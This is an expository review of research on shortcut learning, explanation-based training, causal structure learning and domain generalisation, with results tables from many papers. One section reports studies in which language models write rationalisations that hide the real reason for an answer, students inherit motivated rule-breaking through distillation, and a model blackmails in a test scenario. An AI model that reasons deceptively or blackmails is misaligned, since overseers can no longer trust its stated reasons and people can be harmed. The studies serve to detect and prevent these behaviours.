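| Format | Output |
|---|---|
| Answer only | True |
| Rationale, then answer | Children have to be there in order to wave. True |
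| Answer, then rationale | True. Children have to be there in order to wave |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on everything written so far. For an input x, a rationale r and an answer y, the probability of the whole output is

- p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) if the rationale comes first
- p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) if the answer comes first

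When the answer comes first, the model predicts it from the input alone, as in answer-only training. Learning to write the rationale can then affect the answer only by changing the weights that both tasks share, as with the extra output of the odd-one-out agents. The answer can depend directly on the rationale when the rationale comes first. If the people who wrote the training rationales ignored the shortcut, the rationale gives the model a summary of the input without the shortcut.

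But the input is still there, so the answer can follow the shortcut anyway. The shortcut can also determine which rationale the model writes.

Adding a rationale reduces the answer's share of the training loss. The loss is a sum over tokens, so with a 29-token rationale and a one-token answer, the answer contributes one of thirty terms. This could make the model less likely to learn a shortcut, but it could also slow legitimate learning.

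### Planted cues in GPT-3

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested the rationale-first format on confounded features. They used four datasets with human-written rationales:

- CREAK: is a factual claim true?
- e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from another?
- ComVE: which of two sentences makes more sense?
- SBIC: is a social media post offensive?

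The 1,000 training examples for each dataset were chosen so that all 500 positive examples had a particular cue and none of the 500 negative ones did. The cues were an input longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership of one of two clusters of similar texts formed by a program. A human reader would struggle to notice the last cue. The 500 test examples followed the original distribution, without the planted correlation.

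The main model was the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The figures with a cue are averages over the different cues.

| Dataset | No cue, answers only | No cue, with rationales | Cue, answers only | Cue, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

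Training on rationales helped most on the datasets where ordinarily fine-tuned models relied most on the cue. It lowered the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue from 0.49 to 0.18 on e-SNLI and from 0.54 to 0.23 on CREAK. On ComVE the correlation was only 0.14 with ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little room for improvement.

Ludan and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy a model loses when a cue is present, which makes the method look somewhat better than the raw scores do. On SBIC, rationales reduced that loss by 6.5 points, but 4 of those points arise because the model trained with rationales scored lower without a cue. The method also failed badly in one case, when length was the cue on SBIC. The model scored 50.4% without rationales and 53.4% with them, while guessing would give 50%. One possible reason is that the rationale for an inoffensive post may just say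 that the post implies nothing offensive, which a model that judges posts by length could write as easily as the answer.

Still, nobody had to tell the model what the cue was, or even that there was one, which is an advantage over the image methods that require someone to mark or label the shortcut.

A perfect correlation between cue and label is also the most favourable case for the method. With weaker versions of the cluster cue on e-SNLI, rationales improved accuracy only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8. They lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with no cue and raised it by 18.6 points with a perfectly correlated one.

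Rationales written by a model also helped. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human explanations and the correct answers, and had it write the rest. Training on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human rationales. When the researchers shuffled the rationales among examples with the same label, making them irrelevant, the average gain across three cues was still 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the correctly matched ones. They suggest that writing any explanation may make the model rely less on the cue.

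Smaller models gained less from rationales. The average improvement was about 7 points for the largest GPT-3 and 2 points for the smallest GPT-3, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Rationales made that smallest GPT-3 13 points worse when there was no cue. For two models with fewer than 300 million parameters, rationales reduced reliance on the cues but did not raise accuracy.

### Cues that were already in the data

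In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied the many weak cues that real datasets contain. In SNLI, the entailment dataset that e-SNLI extends, the word "sleeping" tends to go with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. They counted 3,496 such features in SNLI's training data. They fine-tuned six models of 140 to 774 million parameters in the answer-first format and varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

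With few training examples, rationales usually made two of the three model families more robust. With 1,000 examples, they raised the larger BART model's accuracy from 73.8% to 75.9% on test questions whose cues pointed to the wrong answer. With more examples, rationales tended to increase reliance on the cues, except in the larger BART model. Results for the third family, T5, were mixed, and it did worse with rationales at every data size on HANS, a test designed to detect models that judge entailment by superficial sentence structure.

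The content of the rationales mattered here too. Shuffled rationales lowered the BART model's score on the misleading questions by 2.5 points instead of raising it. On a second task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rationales that explained why the right answer was right raised ordinary test accuracy by 2.2 points, while those that explained why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Cutting the second kind to the same maximum length as the first did not help.

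The order of rationale and answer may not explain the difference between the two studies' results, because Ludan and colleagues also used stronger cues, a fixed 1,000 examples and, for their best results, a model over 200 times larger. Neither study trained the same model with both orders, so neither isolates the effect of order. In both studies, small models benefited less.

### When explanations made no difference

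In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed earlier work that trained models to write explanations and found no improvement in task accuracy. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to explain coherently without becoming better at the task.

This conflicts less with the GPT-3 results than it seems to, because rationales also lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets in those experiments when there was no planted cue. The gain appeared only when the training data contained a strong shortcut that the test data lacked, so it would not have shown up in an ordinary test.

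In Hase and Bansal's own experiments, a search component retrieved explanations of related training examples and added them to each new input. In an artificial task, the model saw a list of integers and had to judge whether one number occurred more often than another. A code at the start of the list determined which numbers to compare, and the explanations stated what each code meant. Accuracy was about 62% without explanations and 98% with them. Training on ten times as much data without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%. On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, retrieved explanations did not improve accuracy.

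Another experiment used confounded features. Each list contained two pairs of numbers that the model might compare, but only one pair determined the label. When both pairs gave the same answer throughout training, explanations did not lead the model to use the right pair, even when they mentioned only that pair. Accuracy was around 75%, the score a model would get by answering "yes" if either pair qualified, since it would be right on the half of the test where the pairs agreed and on half of the rest.

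Explanations that listed only the right pair failed even without confounding. Hase and Bansal point out that the designers read the added pair as an instruction to count those numbers, but the model received only two more numbers at the end of a list. The odd-one-out agents also gained nothing from explanations given as inputs, but they followed the explained feature when they had to predict it.

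### Editing the text until the label flips

People can also mark the causal words by rewriting the example. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in 2019, in which annotators change a text just enough to flip its label. "A gripping thriller" might become "a tedious thriller". Both versions go into the training set, without an attribution penalty or any other change to the training method.

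Suppose 90% of the thriller reviews in the original data are positive. Adding an edited copy of each one, with the opposite label, makes exactly half of all thriller reviews positive. The genre then no longer predicts the label, but the adjective still does.

In the experiments by Ross, Peters and Marasović, the larger BART model with 1,000 training examples scored 84.6% on ordinary entailment questions and 71.2% on questions with edited texts. Training it to write rationales raised its score on the edited questions by 1.8 percentage points.

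Counterfactually edited examples have been less successful as training data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on entailment data augmented with such examples generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2022) attributed much of the problem to a lack of variety in the edits, which can teach a model to ignore causal features that the annotators did not change.

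In the thriller example, suppose many reviews also mention whether the writer would watch the film again, and annotators flip the label by changing only the adjective. The remark about watching again then appears in both versions of each review, once with each label. In the augmented data it is as useless for predicting the label as the genre, even though it is good evidence of the writer's opinion. If a new review contains the remark but no adjective that reveals the opinion, the model can only guess. Editing removes the correlation between the label and whatever people leave unchanged, so it works well only if their edits cover the many ways a text can express its label.

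### Rewarding answers or steps

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem by writing their own rationale before they answer. Their training can use outcome supervision, which rewards only a correct final answer, or process supervision, which scores each step.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome supervision favours shortcuts. They assume that a shortcut is much easier to learn than the features that proper reasoning uses, and that in training, once the shortcut is known, those features do not help to predict the reward. A model can then earn nearly the full reward with an internal representation that contains only the shortcut. Training favours features that are easy to learn, so it pushes the model towards such a representation.

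A second theorem concerns data. If the shortcut works on a share η of all possible problems, and a model that uses only the shortcut has an average loss of at least δ on the others, then

expected loss ≥ (1 − η) · δ

For η = 0.8 and δ = 1, the loss is at least 0.2 no matter how many training examples there are. This is another form of the earlier point about confounded features.

Process supervision blocks the shortcut if a model that relies on it can't write steps that pass the checks. That condition assumes much of the conclusion. A model might use the shortcut to reach an answer and then write steps that lead to it, and a lenient checker would reward those steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues accept that checkers are imperfect, but argue that the method still works as long as the checker's shortcuts differ from the model's.

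The experiment used 472 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Another language model rewrote each problem under a changed rule. For example, addition might come before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The shortcut here is the ordinary rule, which the model being studied had learned long before.

| Model | Supervision | Ordinary rules | Changed rules | Difference (points) |
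|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | −29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | −11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | −35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | −7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | −24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | −11.0 |

Models trained with outcome supervision often restated the new rule correctly but then used the old one in their calculations. The differences between the two versions of each model are large and consistent. The paper describes its evaluation in detail but gives very little information about how the two versions were trained, so something other than the type of reward may have contributed. The models are also small by 2026 standards.

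### Learning rationales from a stronger model

Small models often learn to reason by imitating rationales from a larger one. The usual filter keeps any rationale that ends in the right answer, even if the reasoning doesn't support that answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small models trained on such rationales learn to predict the answer directly from the question. The paper's method, CoPeD, trains the small model to write a correct rationale followed by the answer, and to repair faulty rationales.

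CoPeD also gives more weight to examples whose rationale and answer fit together. If Lᵣ is the student's loss on the rationale and Lₐ its loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

exp( −(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ )

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum in the inner brackets always equals twice the larger loss, so an example counts for little if the student finds either part hard. This should reduce the influence of muddled rationales. It could also backfire, because a student that already relies on a shortcut will have a high loss on exactly those examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

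The students learned from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The last column averages their accuracy on four other benchmarks.

| Student | Training | BIG-Bench Hard | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Rationale, then answer | 58.5% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Rationales and answers as separate tasks | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | CasCoD, an earlier two-step method | 60.2% | 47.3% |
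| LLaMA2-7B | CoPeD | 69.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale, then answer | 72.5% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationales and answers as separate tasks | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | CasCoD | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | CoPeD | 75.2% | 57.7% |

CoPeD did best on familiar tasks, but its lead mostly disappeared on unfamiliar ones, and with Mistral it fell behind CasCoD. The plain rationale-first format beat the separate-tasks format by about 14 points on familiar problems but did slightly worse on unfamiliar ones, so a format that looks better in development may not transfer better. None of these student models was trained on answers alone, so this comparison can't establish whether rationales improve accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues did test agents with and without explanations, and explanations raised out-of-domain scores in every case.

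### Finding shortcuts in the gradients

Another approach is to look for the training examples that teach a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, shortcut-aware reasoning training (SART). SART examines each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would move the model's weights. It treats an example as suspect if its gradient differs from one computed on a trusted validation set, or if most of the gradient comes from the answer tokens instead of the reasoning. It then gives suspect examples less weight and removes part of their gradient.

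The SART experiments used a tiny model with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. In the training data, 70% of examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. On test cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy was 19.4% with ordinary training, 47.7% with a method that removes harmful examples, and 87.9% with SART.

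That last figure calls for caution. In the paper's own search over settings, the chosen settings scored 74.2% on the same measure. The method also depends on 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule, and none of the eleven competing methods simply trained on them.

The step that edits gradients is also odd, because it can remove helpful components as well as harmful ones. It removes the part of a suspicious gradient that lies along the validation gradient. If the validation gradient is (1, 0) and an example's gradient is (−0.2, 1), this leaves (0, 1) and removes a harmful component. But a gradient of (0.2, 1) also counts as suspicious under the chosen threshold, and the step then removes its only helpful component.

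### Rationales that are rationalisations

The reasoning a language model writes is often unrelated to how it reaches its answer, although training on rationales assumes a connection. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. This is motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts from a conclusion and builds an argument to fit it. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations could detect it even when the written reasoning showed little sign of it, and some could do so before the model wrote any reasoning.

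A model trained to write its rationale before its answer may still compute the answer while reading the input, including any shortcut it contains, and then write a rationale that leads to that answer. The format therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the rationale.

A student can learn this habit from a teacher. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (November 2026), Koghuashvili started with a version of the model Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. This teacher and the original model each wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

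- dilemmas in which either the gamble or the guaranteed option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

Koghuashvili fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each of the six resulting datasets. Students trained on the motivated teacher's text also became motivated reasoners, and could learn to rationalise breaking the rule. The effect also appeared in students based on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and a distilled Llama 8B. The teacher had acquired this habit through reinforcement learning, but ordinary training on its text was enough to produce it in the students.

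The most worrying point is that this could happen with dilemmas in which both options were allowed. Their rationales had no violation to excuse, so a filter for rule-breaking would have passed them all. Perhaps the students learned a preference for gambling from these rationales, though none needed to state it, and then produced the excuses themselves when a rule forbade the gamble.

Filtering can also fail when an unwanted behaviour comes from the model that wrote the training responses. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. They traced two unwanted behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to that source. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the behaviour, but deleting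 the prompts did not. Anyone who trains a model on written reasons, including ethical ones, therefore has to consider how the author of those reasons behaves as well as whether each reason reads well.

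## Experiments that make models learn causal structure

Causal structure learning does not depend on a person's marks or rationales, and it covers three different tasks. Causal discovery recovers the graph that connects variables somebody has already defined and measured. Causal representation learning starts from raw data such as pixels, so it must also find the causally relevant features. In the third task, researchers train language models on solved examples of causal inference, in the hope that the models learn rules they can apply to new problems.

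### Three variables and their arrows

The PC algorithm, a standard method for causal discovery, infers causal structure from independence relations among variables. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) divides the algorithm into stages. For example, suppose a program has daily records of whether it rained, how wet a road was, and whether there was an accident.

1. The program links every pair of variables, then deletes any link between two variables that become independent when others are held fixed. Rain goes with accidents overall, but among days when the road was equally wet, rain makes no difference. The program deletes that link, which leaves rain — wet road — accident.
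2. It looks for colliders, variables that two others both influence. If rain and accidents both made the road wet, they would be independent overall and become dependent among equally wet days. The records show the opposite, so the wet road is not a collider.
3. It adds any arrow whose reverse would create a loop or a new collider. Here there are none.

Three graphs remain:

- rain → wet road → accident
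- accident → wet road → rain
- rain ← wet road → accident

These graphs imply exactly the same independences, so they form a Markov equivalence class, and no number of further records can distinguish them. A person uses background knowledge to pick the first, in which rain wets the road and the wet road causes accidents. An intervention would also settle it. If someone hoses the road on random days and accidents increase but rain does not, only the first graph fits.

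Observation alone can show which way some causal arrows point. Suppose rain falls on half of all days, a sprinkler runs on half of them independently, and either one makes a lawn wet. Across all days, knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't change the probability of rain. On days with a wet lawn, the probability of rain is 2/3, and it rises to 1 if the sprinkler was off. This pattern identifies the lawn as a collider, a variable that both arrows point to.

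The procedure assumes that the graph has no loops, that no hidden confounder links the variables, and that each variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence, given its direct causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph. A drug that lowers blood pressure directly and raises it by the same amount through a side effect would violate faithfulness. The two effects would cancel, so the program would find no association and delete the link. The search space is also large, with 25 possible loop-free graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

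### Networks that learn to draw the graph

Supervised causal learning replaces the fixed procedure with a trained network. A generator produces causal graphs and samples a dataset from each, and the network learns to predict the graph from the dataset. Researchers seldom know the true graph behind real data, so nearly all the training examples are synthetic. The network can therefore fail on data unlike the synthetic data it was trained on.

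In *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the generator's graph type, mechanism (linear or one of two nonlinear kinds) and noise. In one set of experiments, the network had to identify which variables were linked, but not the direction of the links. The table gives its AUC for ranking real links above absent ones, averaged over six test settings.

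| Training data compared with test data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Same graph type, mechanism and noise | 0.93 |
| Different graph type | 0.80 |
| Different noise | 0.80 |
| Different mechanism | 0.68 |
| Every ingredient present, but not in the tested combination | 0.78 |

In the last row, the network was trained on each mechanism with both types of graph, but never with the noise paired with that mechanism in the test. It did no better than networks trained on a single mechanism with the wrong noise, so training on the test noise with other mechanisms did not help. It also had only about 330 examples of each combination, compared with 2,000 in the other rows.

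The drop on real data was larger. AVICI, a published network trained on a wide range of synthetic data, had an AUC of 0.98 on data resembling its training set. On the Sachs dataset, which contains 853 measurements of 11 proteins in cells, it scored 0.62, while the much older PC algorithm scored 0.67. On simulated gene-expression data, AVICI did better than PC (0.65 against 0.58).

Deng and colleagues propose training a new network for each dataset. Their method starts from a rough graph and makes 2,000 small random changes, guided by a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra links. It keeps the last 200 graphs, fits each one's mechanisms to the real data, and generates a synthetic dataset from each fitted model. A network trained on these 200 pairs of graphs and datasets then predicts the graph for the real data. This raised the AUC to 0.79 on the protein data and 0.80 on the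 gene-expression data. The best-scoring graph from the search reached only 0.67 on the protein data, so training the network improved on the search alone there.

The result depends on the starting graph. From a random start, the protein score was 0.59, or 0.72 with 5,000 changes. In the published description, the search accepts a change with a probability based on the ratio of the new score to the old one. Because the reported scores are negative, this ratio favours worse graphs, so the code presumably uses a different rule.

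### Choosing what should stay the same

Methods for images often look for features that meet an invariance condition across environments, as IRM does, but the right condition depends on the causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026) consider three structures in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*.

| Structure | Medical example | What should be the same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
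| Anti-causal | Symptoms that a disease produces | The features, among examples with the same label |
| Confounded-descendant | Biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis | The label, among examples with the same features |
| Confounded-outcome | Vital signs that reflect the disease and its unrecorded severity | The overall mix of features |

Enforcing the wrong condition can remove useful information. For example, if a disease is common in only one of two hospitals, a method that makes the features from both hospitals too similar can make the disease impossible to detect from those features.

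Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, chooses the condition during training. It measures how badly the current features violate each one, giving V₁, V₂ and V₃, and assigns the weights

αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ)

The method then minimises the prediction error in the harder environments plus a penalty for violating the conditions, which depends mostly on the conditions with high weights. If the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20, the weights are nearly equal at β = 1 (36%, 33% and 30%), but at β = 50 the first condition gets 98%. Training raises β gradually, so the choice settles only after the features have become informative. The method selects one of three structures and learns features to match, but it doesn't recover a full graph or separate the individual causes.

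SaCRL usually identifies the structure used to generate the data. With 5,000 synthetic examples from three environments, it chose correctly in at least 95% of runs, but with 500 examples it identified the anti-causal structure in 68% of runs. On data simulated from published causal graphs, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs. One of these graphs was the protein graph that Deng and colleagues used as the correct answer. Behnam and Wang found that this graph fits its own data weakly, which makes scores measured against it harder to interpret.

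The evidence that the correct structure improves OOD accuracy is weaker. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL scored 45.2% in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. Behnam and Wang classify the problem as anti-causal, the structure SaCRL selected in 92% of runs, and attribute IRM's low score to enforcing the wrong condition. However, all three methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing. CIRCE, which always enforces the anti-causal condition, scored 10.3%, about what a model would get by using colour alone.

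The digit's shape also satisfies all three conditions in this dataset, because the mix of shapes and their relation to the label are the same in both training environments. IRM's condition therefore allows the right solution, so something else must have caused IRM to fail. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of SaCRL's penalty by checking accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do in practice.

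On three image collections, which together contain photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 points when the methods trained only the upper layers of a network. The lead disappeared in the one case where they trained the whole network (95.0% against 95.1%). On PACS, the collection for which Behnam and Wang analysed the choice of structure, a statistical test rejected all three conditions for every choice of test domain, so the gains there can't come from having found the true structure.

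A simulation in which inputs and labels influence each other supports the same conclusion. At the midpoint, where the two directions were equally strong, none of the three structures was correct, yet SaCRL scored 73.9% and ERM 61.2%. SaCRL split its weight almost evenly between two conditions, which may have worked as a compromise. Its lead fell to 7 points when the environments were nearly identical. The statistical test is meant to detect when no structure fits. It did so for mixtures slightly to either side of the midpoint, but not at the midpoint itself (p = 0.18).

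### Planning with a learned graph

A robot's next position can't influence its current one, so every causal arrow must run from the present state and action to the next state. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) uses this constraint to simplify causal discovery. Its system, CADY, learns to predict what each action will do, and a planner compares the predicted results of many possible actions before choosing one.

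CADY first trains a network in which every input can affect every prediction. An attribution method then estimates how much each input contributed to each prediction, and CADY converts these estimates into probabilities that a causal link exists. A second network predicts each part of the next state separately. For each prediction, it samples a graph from these probabilities and hides the internal features that the graph doesn't link to that part of the state.

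The main comparison was with PETS, an established planning method that uses an ensemble of ordinary neural networks. When one sensor reading froze early in a trial, PETS lost 1.6% more of its performance than CADY when balancing a pole on a cart, and 6.1% more when pushing an object with a robot arm. With noisy readings, the differences were 1.2% and 13%. Using one fixed graph instead of sampling a new one each time reduced CADY's performance by 3.2% and 5.8% on the two tasks, so part of the benefit comes from allowing for uncertainty about the graph.

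The differences were larger for a simulated ground vehicle with noisy position estimates. CADY completed one mission in 85.7% of trials and PETS in 55.7%. On a mission with a steep climb, CADY succeeded in 27% of trials and PETS in 2.8%. But in another set of trials without added noise, CADY completed the first mission every time and PETS 45% of the time. Much of CADY's advantage may therefore come from a better model of ordinary driving.

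Murillo-González and colleagues also changed the vehicle's response to its controls without telling the model. CADY's prediction error rose by 0.010 when the change affected turning and by 0.016 when it affected forward speed. This fits the true causal graph, in which turning influences only the vehicle's heading, while speed influences both coordinates of its position.

These results don't show that the learned graph is causal, and Murillo-González and colleagues call the method only "causally-informed". Attribution measures what the first network relies on, so any shortcut that network uses would appear as a probable cause. The mask acts on internal features, each of which can combine several inputs, so removing a link doesn't fully block the corresponding input.

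### Teaching the rules as text

Corr2Cause, a benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), uses more than 200,000 artificial examples to test whether language models can work out what follows from the facts of a causal problem stated in words. An example might state that A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C, then ask whether A directly causes B. It does, because B must be a collider. The correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every graph in the equivalence class, so "rain makes the road wet" would not be a valid conclusion from the accident records above.

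Fine-tuned language models scored well on this skill until the wording of the questions changed. A version of RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 94.7, where random guessing scores about 20, but fell to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the questions and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables. A fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 with renamed variables. These changes don't affect the logic, so the models must have relied heavily on the wording. *CausalFlip* (2026) tests for this weakness by placing similarly worded questions with different answers in the training and test sets, so that a model that relies on wording fails.

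Newer models do much better without any fine-tuning on the benchmark. GPT-4 had scored 29, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 66 when Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar described the steps of the PC algorithm in a prompt. Prompting for each stage separately, with the previous stage's result as input, raised o3-mini's score to 84 and DeepSeek-R1's from 65 to 80. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones probably score higher.

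In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a small transformer the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They trained it from scratch on about 175,000 examples such as "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C? Yes", with random names for the variables. The training chains had three to six variables, and the test included chains of up to 15.

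One training set contained only forward chains, which always name a cause before its effects. Another also contained chains with some links reversed. These results are for models without an explicit signal of word position. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Forward chains, 15 variables | Chains with some reversed links, 15 variables | Fully reversed chains, 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on forward chains only | 87% | 53% | 13% |
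| Trained on both kinds | 70% | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 89% | 86% | 92% |

The model trained only on forward chains extended its rule to chains more than twice as long as any in training. But its 13% accuracy is far below chance, which suggests that the rule was closer to "whatever comes first in the text is the cause". This shortcut and the real rule give the same answers on forward chains of any length, so testing on longer ones could not distinguish them. Varied training data removed the shortcut but somewhat reduced accuracy on long forward chains. The 91% accuracy does not show that the model can handle an unfamiliar structure, because about 12,000 training chains happened to be fully reversed.

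Vashishtha and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such examples and tested it on Corr2Cause, which it had not trained on. Its F1 score rose from 18 to 37, so training on a simple rule improved performance on a harder task, though the final score is still low.

### Training on experiments

Language models could also learn about causes from records of interventions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested whether a larger share of such records in training makes a model better at predicting effects. It used a transformer with 26 million parameters, trained on artificial records instead of ordinary language.

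Each test world was an instance of Simpson's paradox. Raising X increased Y, but a hidden confounder made the two negatively correlated in ordinary observations. The model was given a few records and had to predict Y after X was set to various values. Increasing the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100% did not make the model more likely to predict the direction of the effect correctly. Its predicted effects grew in magnitude but stayed negative, like the observed correlation.

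The records included with each question mattered more. Xun trained separate models on interventional questions with different kinds of records and tested them on the same 50 worlds.

| Records supplied with each question | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

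The first row is unsurprising because observations alone can't reveal the direction of an effect when there may be a hidden confounder. In the second row, the model had the experimental evidence it needed but often followed the observations. When Xun removed the observations at test time, the same model correctly predicted the direction in 7 of 9 worlds, so it had learned to use the experiments. Doubling the number of experiments while keeping the observations did not help.

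The model became less accurate as it received more observations, answering correctly in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four. Replacing the four observations with zeros restored most of its accuracy, so the length or format of the input was not the main cause. Xun suggests that following the correlation was a reasonable habit to learn, because in most training questions the two variables had no hidden confounder and the correlation gave the right sign.

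The problem also appeared in a larger model, with 0.93 billion parameters. It predicted the wrong direction in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed records and in 3 of 50 with experiments only. However, it often predicted almost no effect, and even with experiments only it was right in just 14 worlds. Xun did not separate the effect of the model's size from that of its training.

Models that learned from experiments still picked up a new shortcut. In all the Simpson's paradox worlds, raising X increased Y. When Xun tested the models on small causal graphs from CLadder, an existing benchmark, they usually predicted an increase even where the true effect was a decrease. The model trained only with experiments got the direction wrong in 24 of 27 such cases. Xun then retrained it on worlds where effects went either way. It learned to identify the direction correctly in new worlds from the same generator,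 but its bias towards positive effects on CLadder hardly changed.

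## Tests on naturally occurring shifts

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which feature would stop being predictive. Benchmarks of natural shifts use data that already come from different sources, such as several hospitals, US states or image collections. Researchers train a model on some sources and test it on another. Two hospitals differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows in advance which features will fail, or whether any will. This is closer to the problem developers face, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a causal method does no better than ERM, it may not have found the causal features, those features may not have helped, or the data may contain no shortcut worth avoiding.

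### DomainBed

Domain generalisation methods train a model on data from several environments, with none from the test environment. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty such methods, but had tested them on different data and under different rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test suite, DomainBed, and used it to compare ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM.

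Two of DomainBed's seven image datasets, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits, are synthetic. The other five contain real differences between sources. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals taken at different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn, trained on the rest, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

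They looked closely at how researchers choose a method's settings, such as the weight of the IRM penalty. The table gives accuracy under two rules for choosing these settings. The first, which is realistic, uses held-out data from the training environments. The second uses the test environment itself, as some earlier work may have done. Accuracies are averaged over the choice of test environment.

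| Datasets | ERM, settings chosen on training environments | IRM, same rule | ERM, settings chosen on test environment | IRM, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Five natural datasets | 63.8% | 62.5% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| All seven | 67.0% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM did much better than ERM on Colored MNIST, the dataset designed for it, but only when the settings were chosen using the test environment. Regardless of how the settings were chosen, IRM did slightly worse than ERM on the natural datasets, and no method improved on ERM's overall average by more than one point.

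ERM had become stronger. On PACS it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result from a special method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. A developer who randomly changes the colours in effect tells the network that colour doesn't matter, so augmentation supplies some of the same information as an explanation.

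They also had doubts about the datasets. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally collect some labelled cartoons, and it isn't obvious why a network trained only on photographs should be expected to classify cartoons without them. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### Intensive care and chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with ERM and seven special methods in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. In one task, a network used records from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The data covered 30,680 patients in the United States. The network trained on three regions and was tested on the South, whose patients looked the most distinctive.

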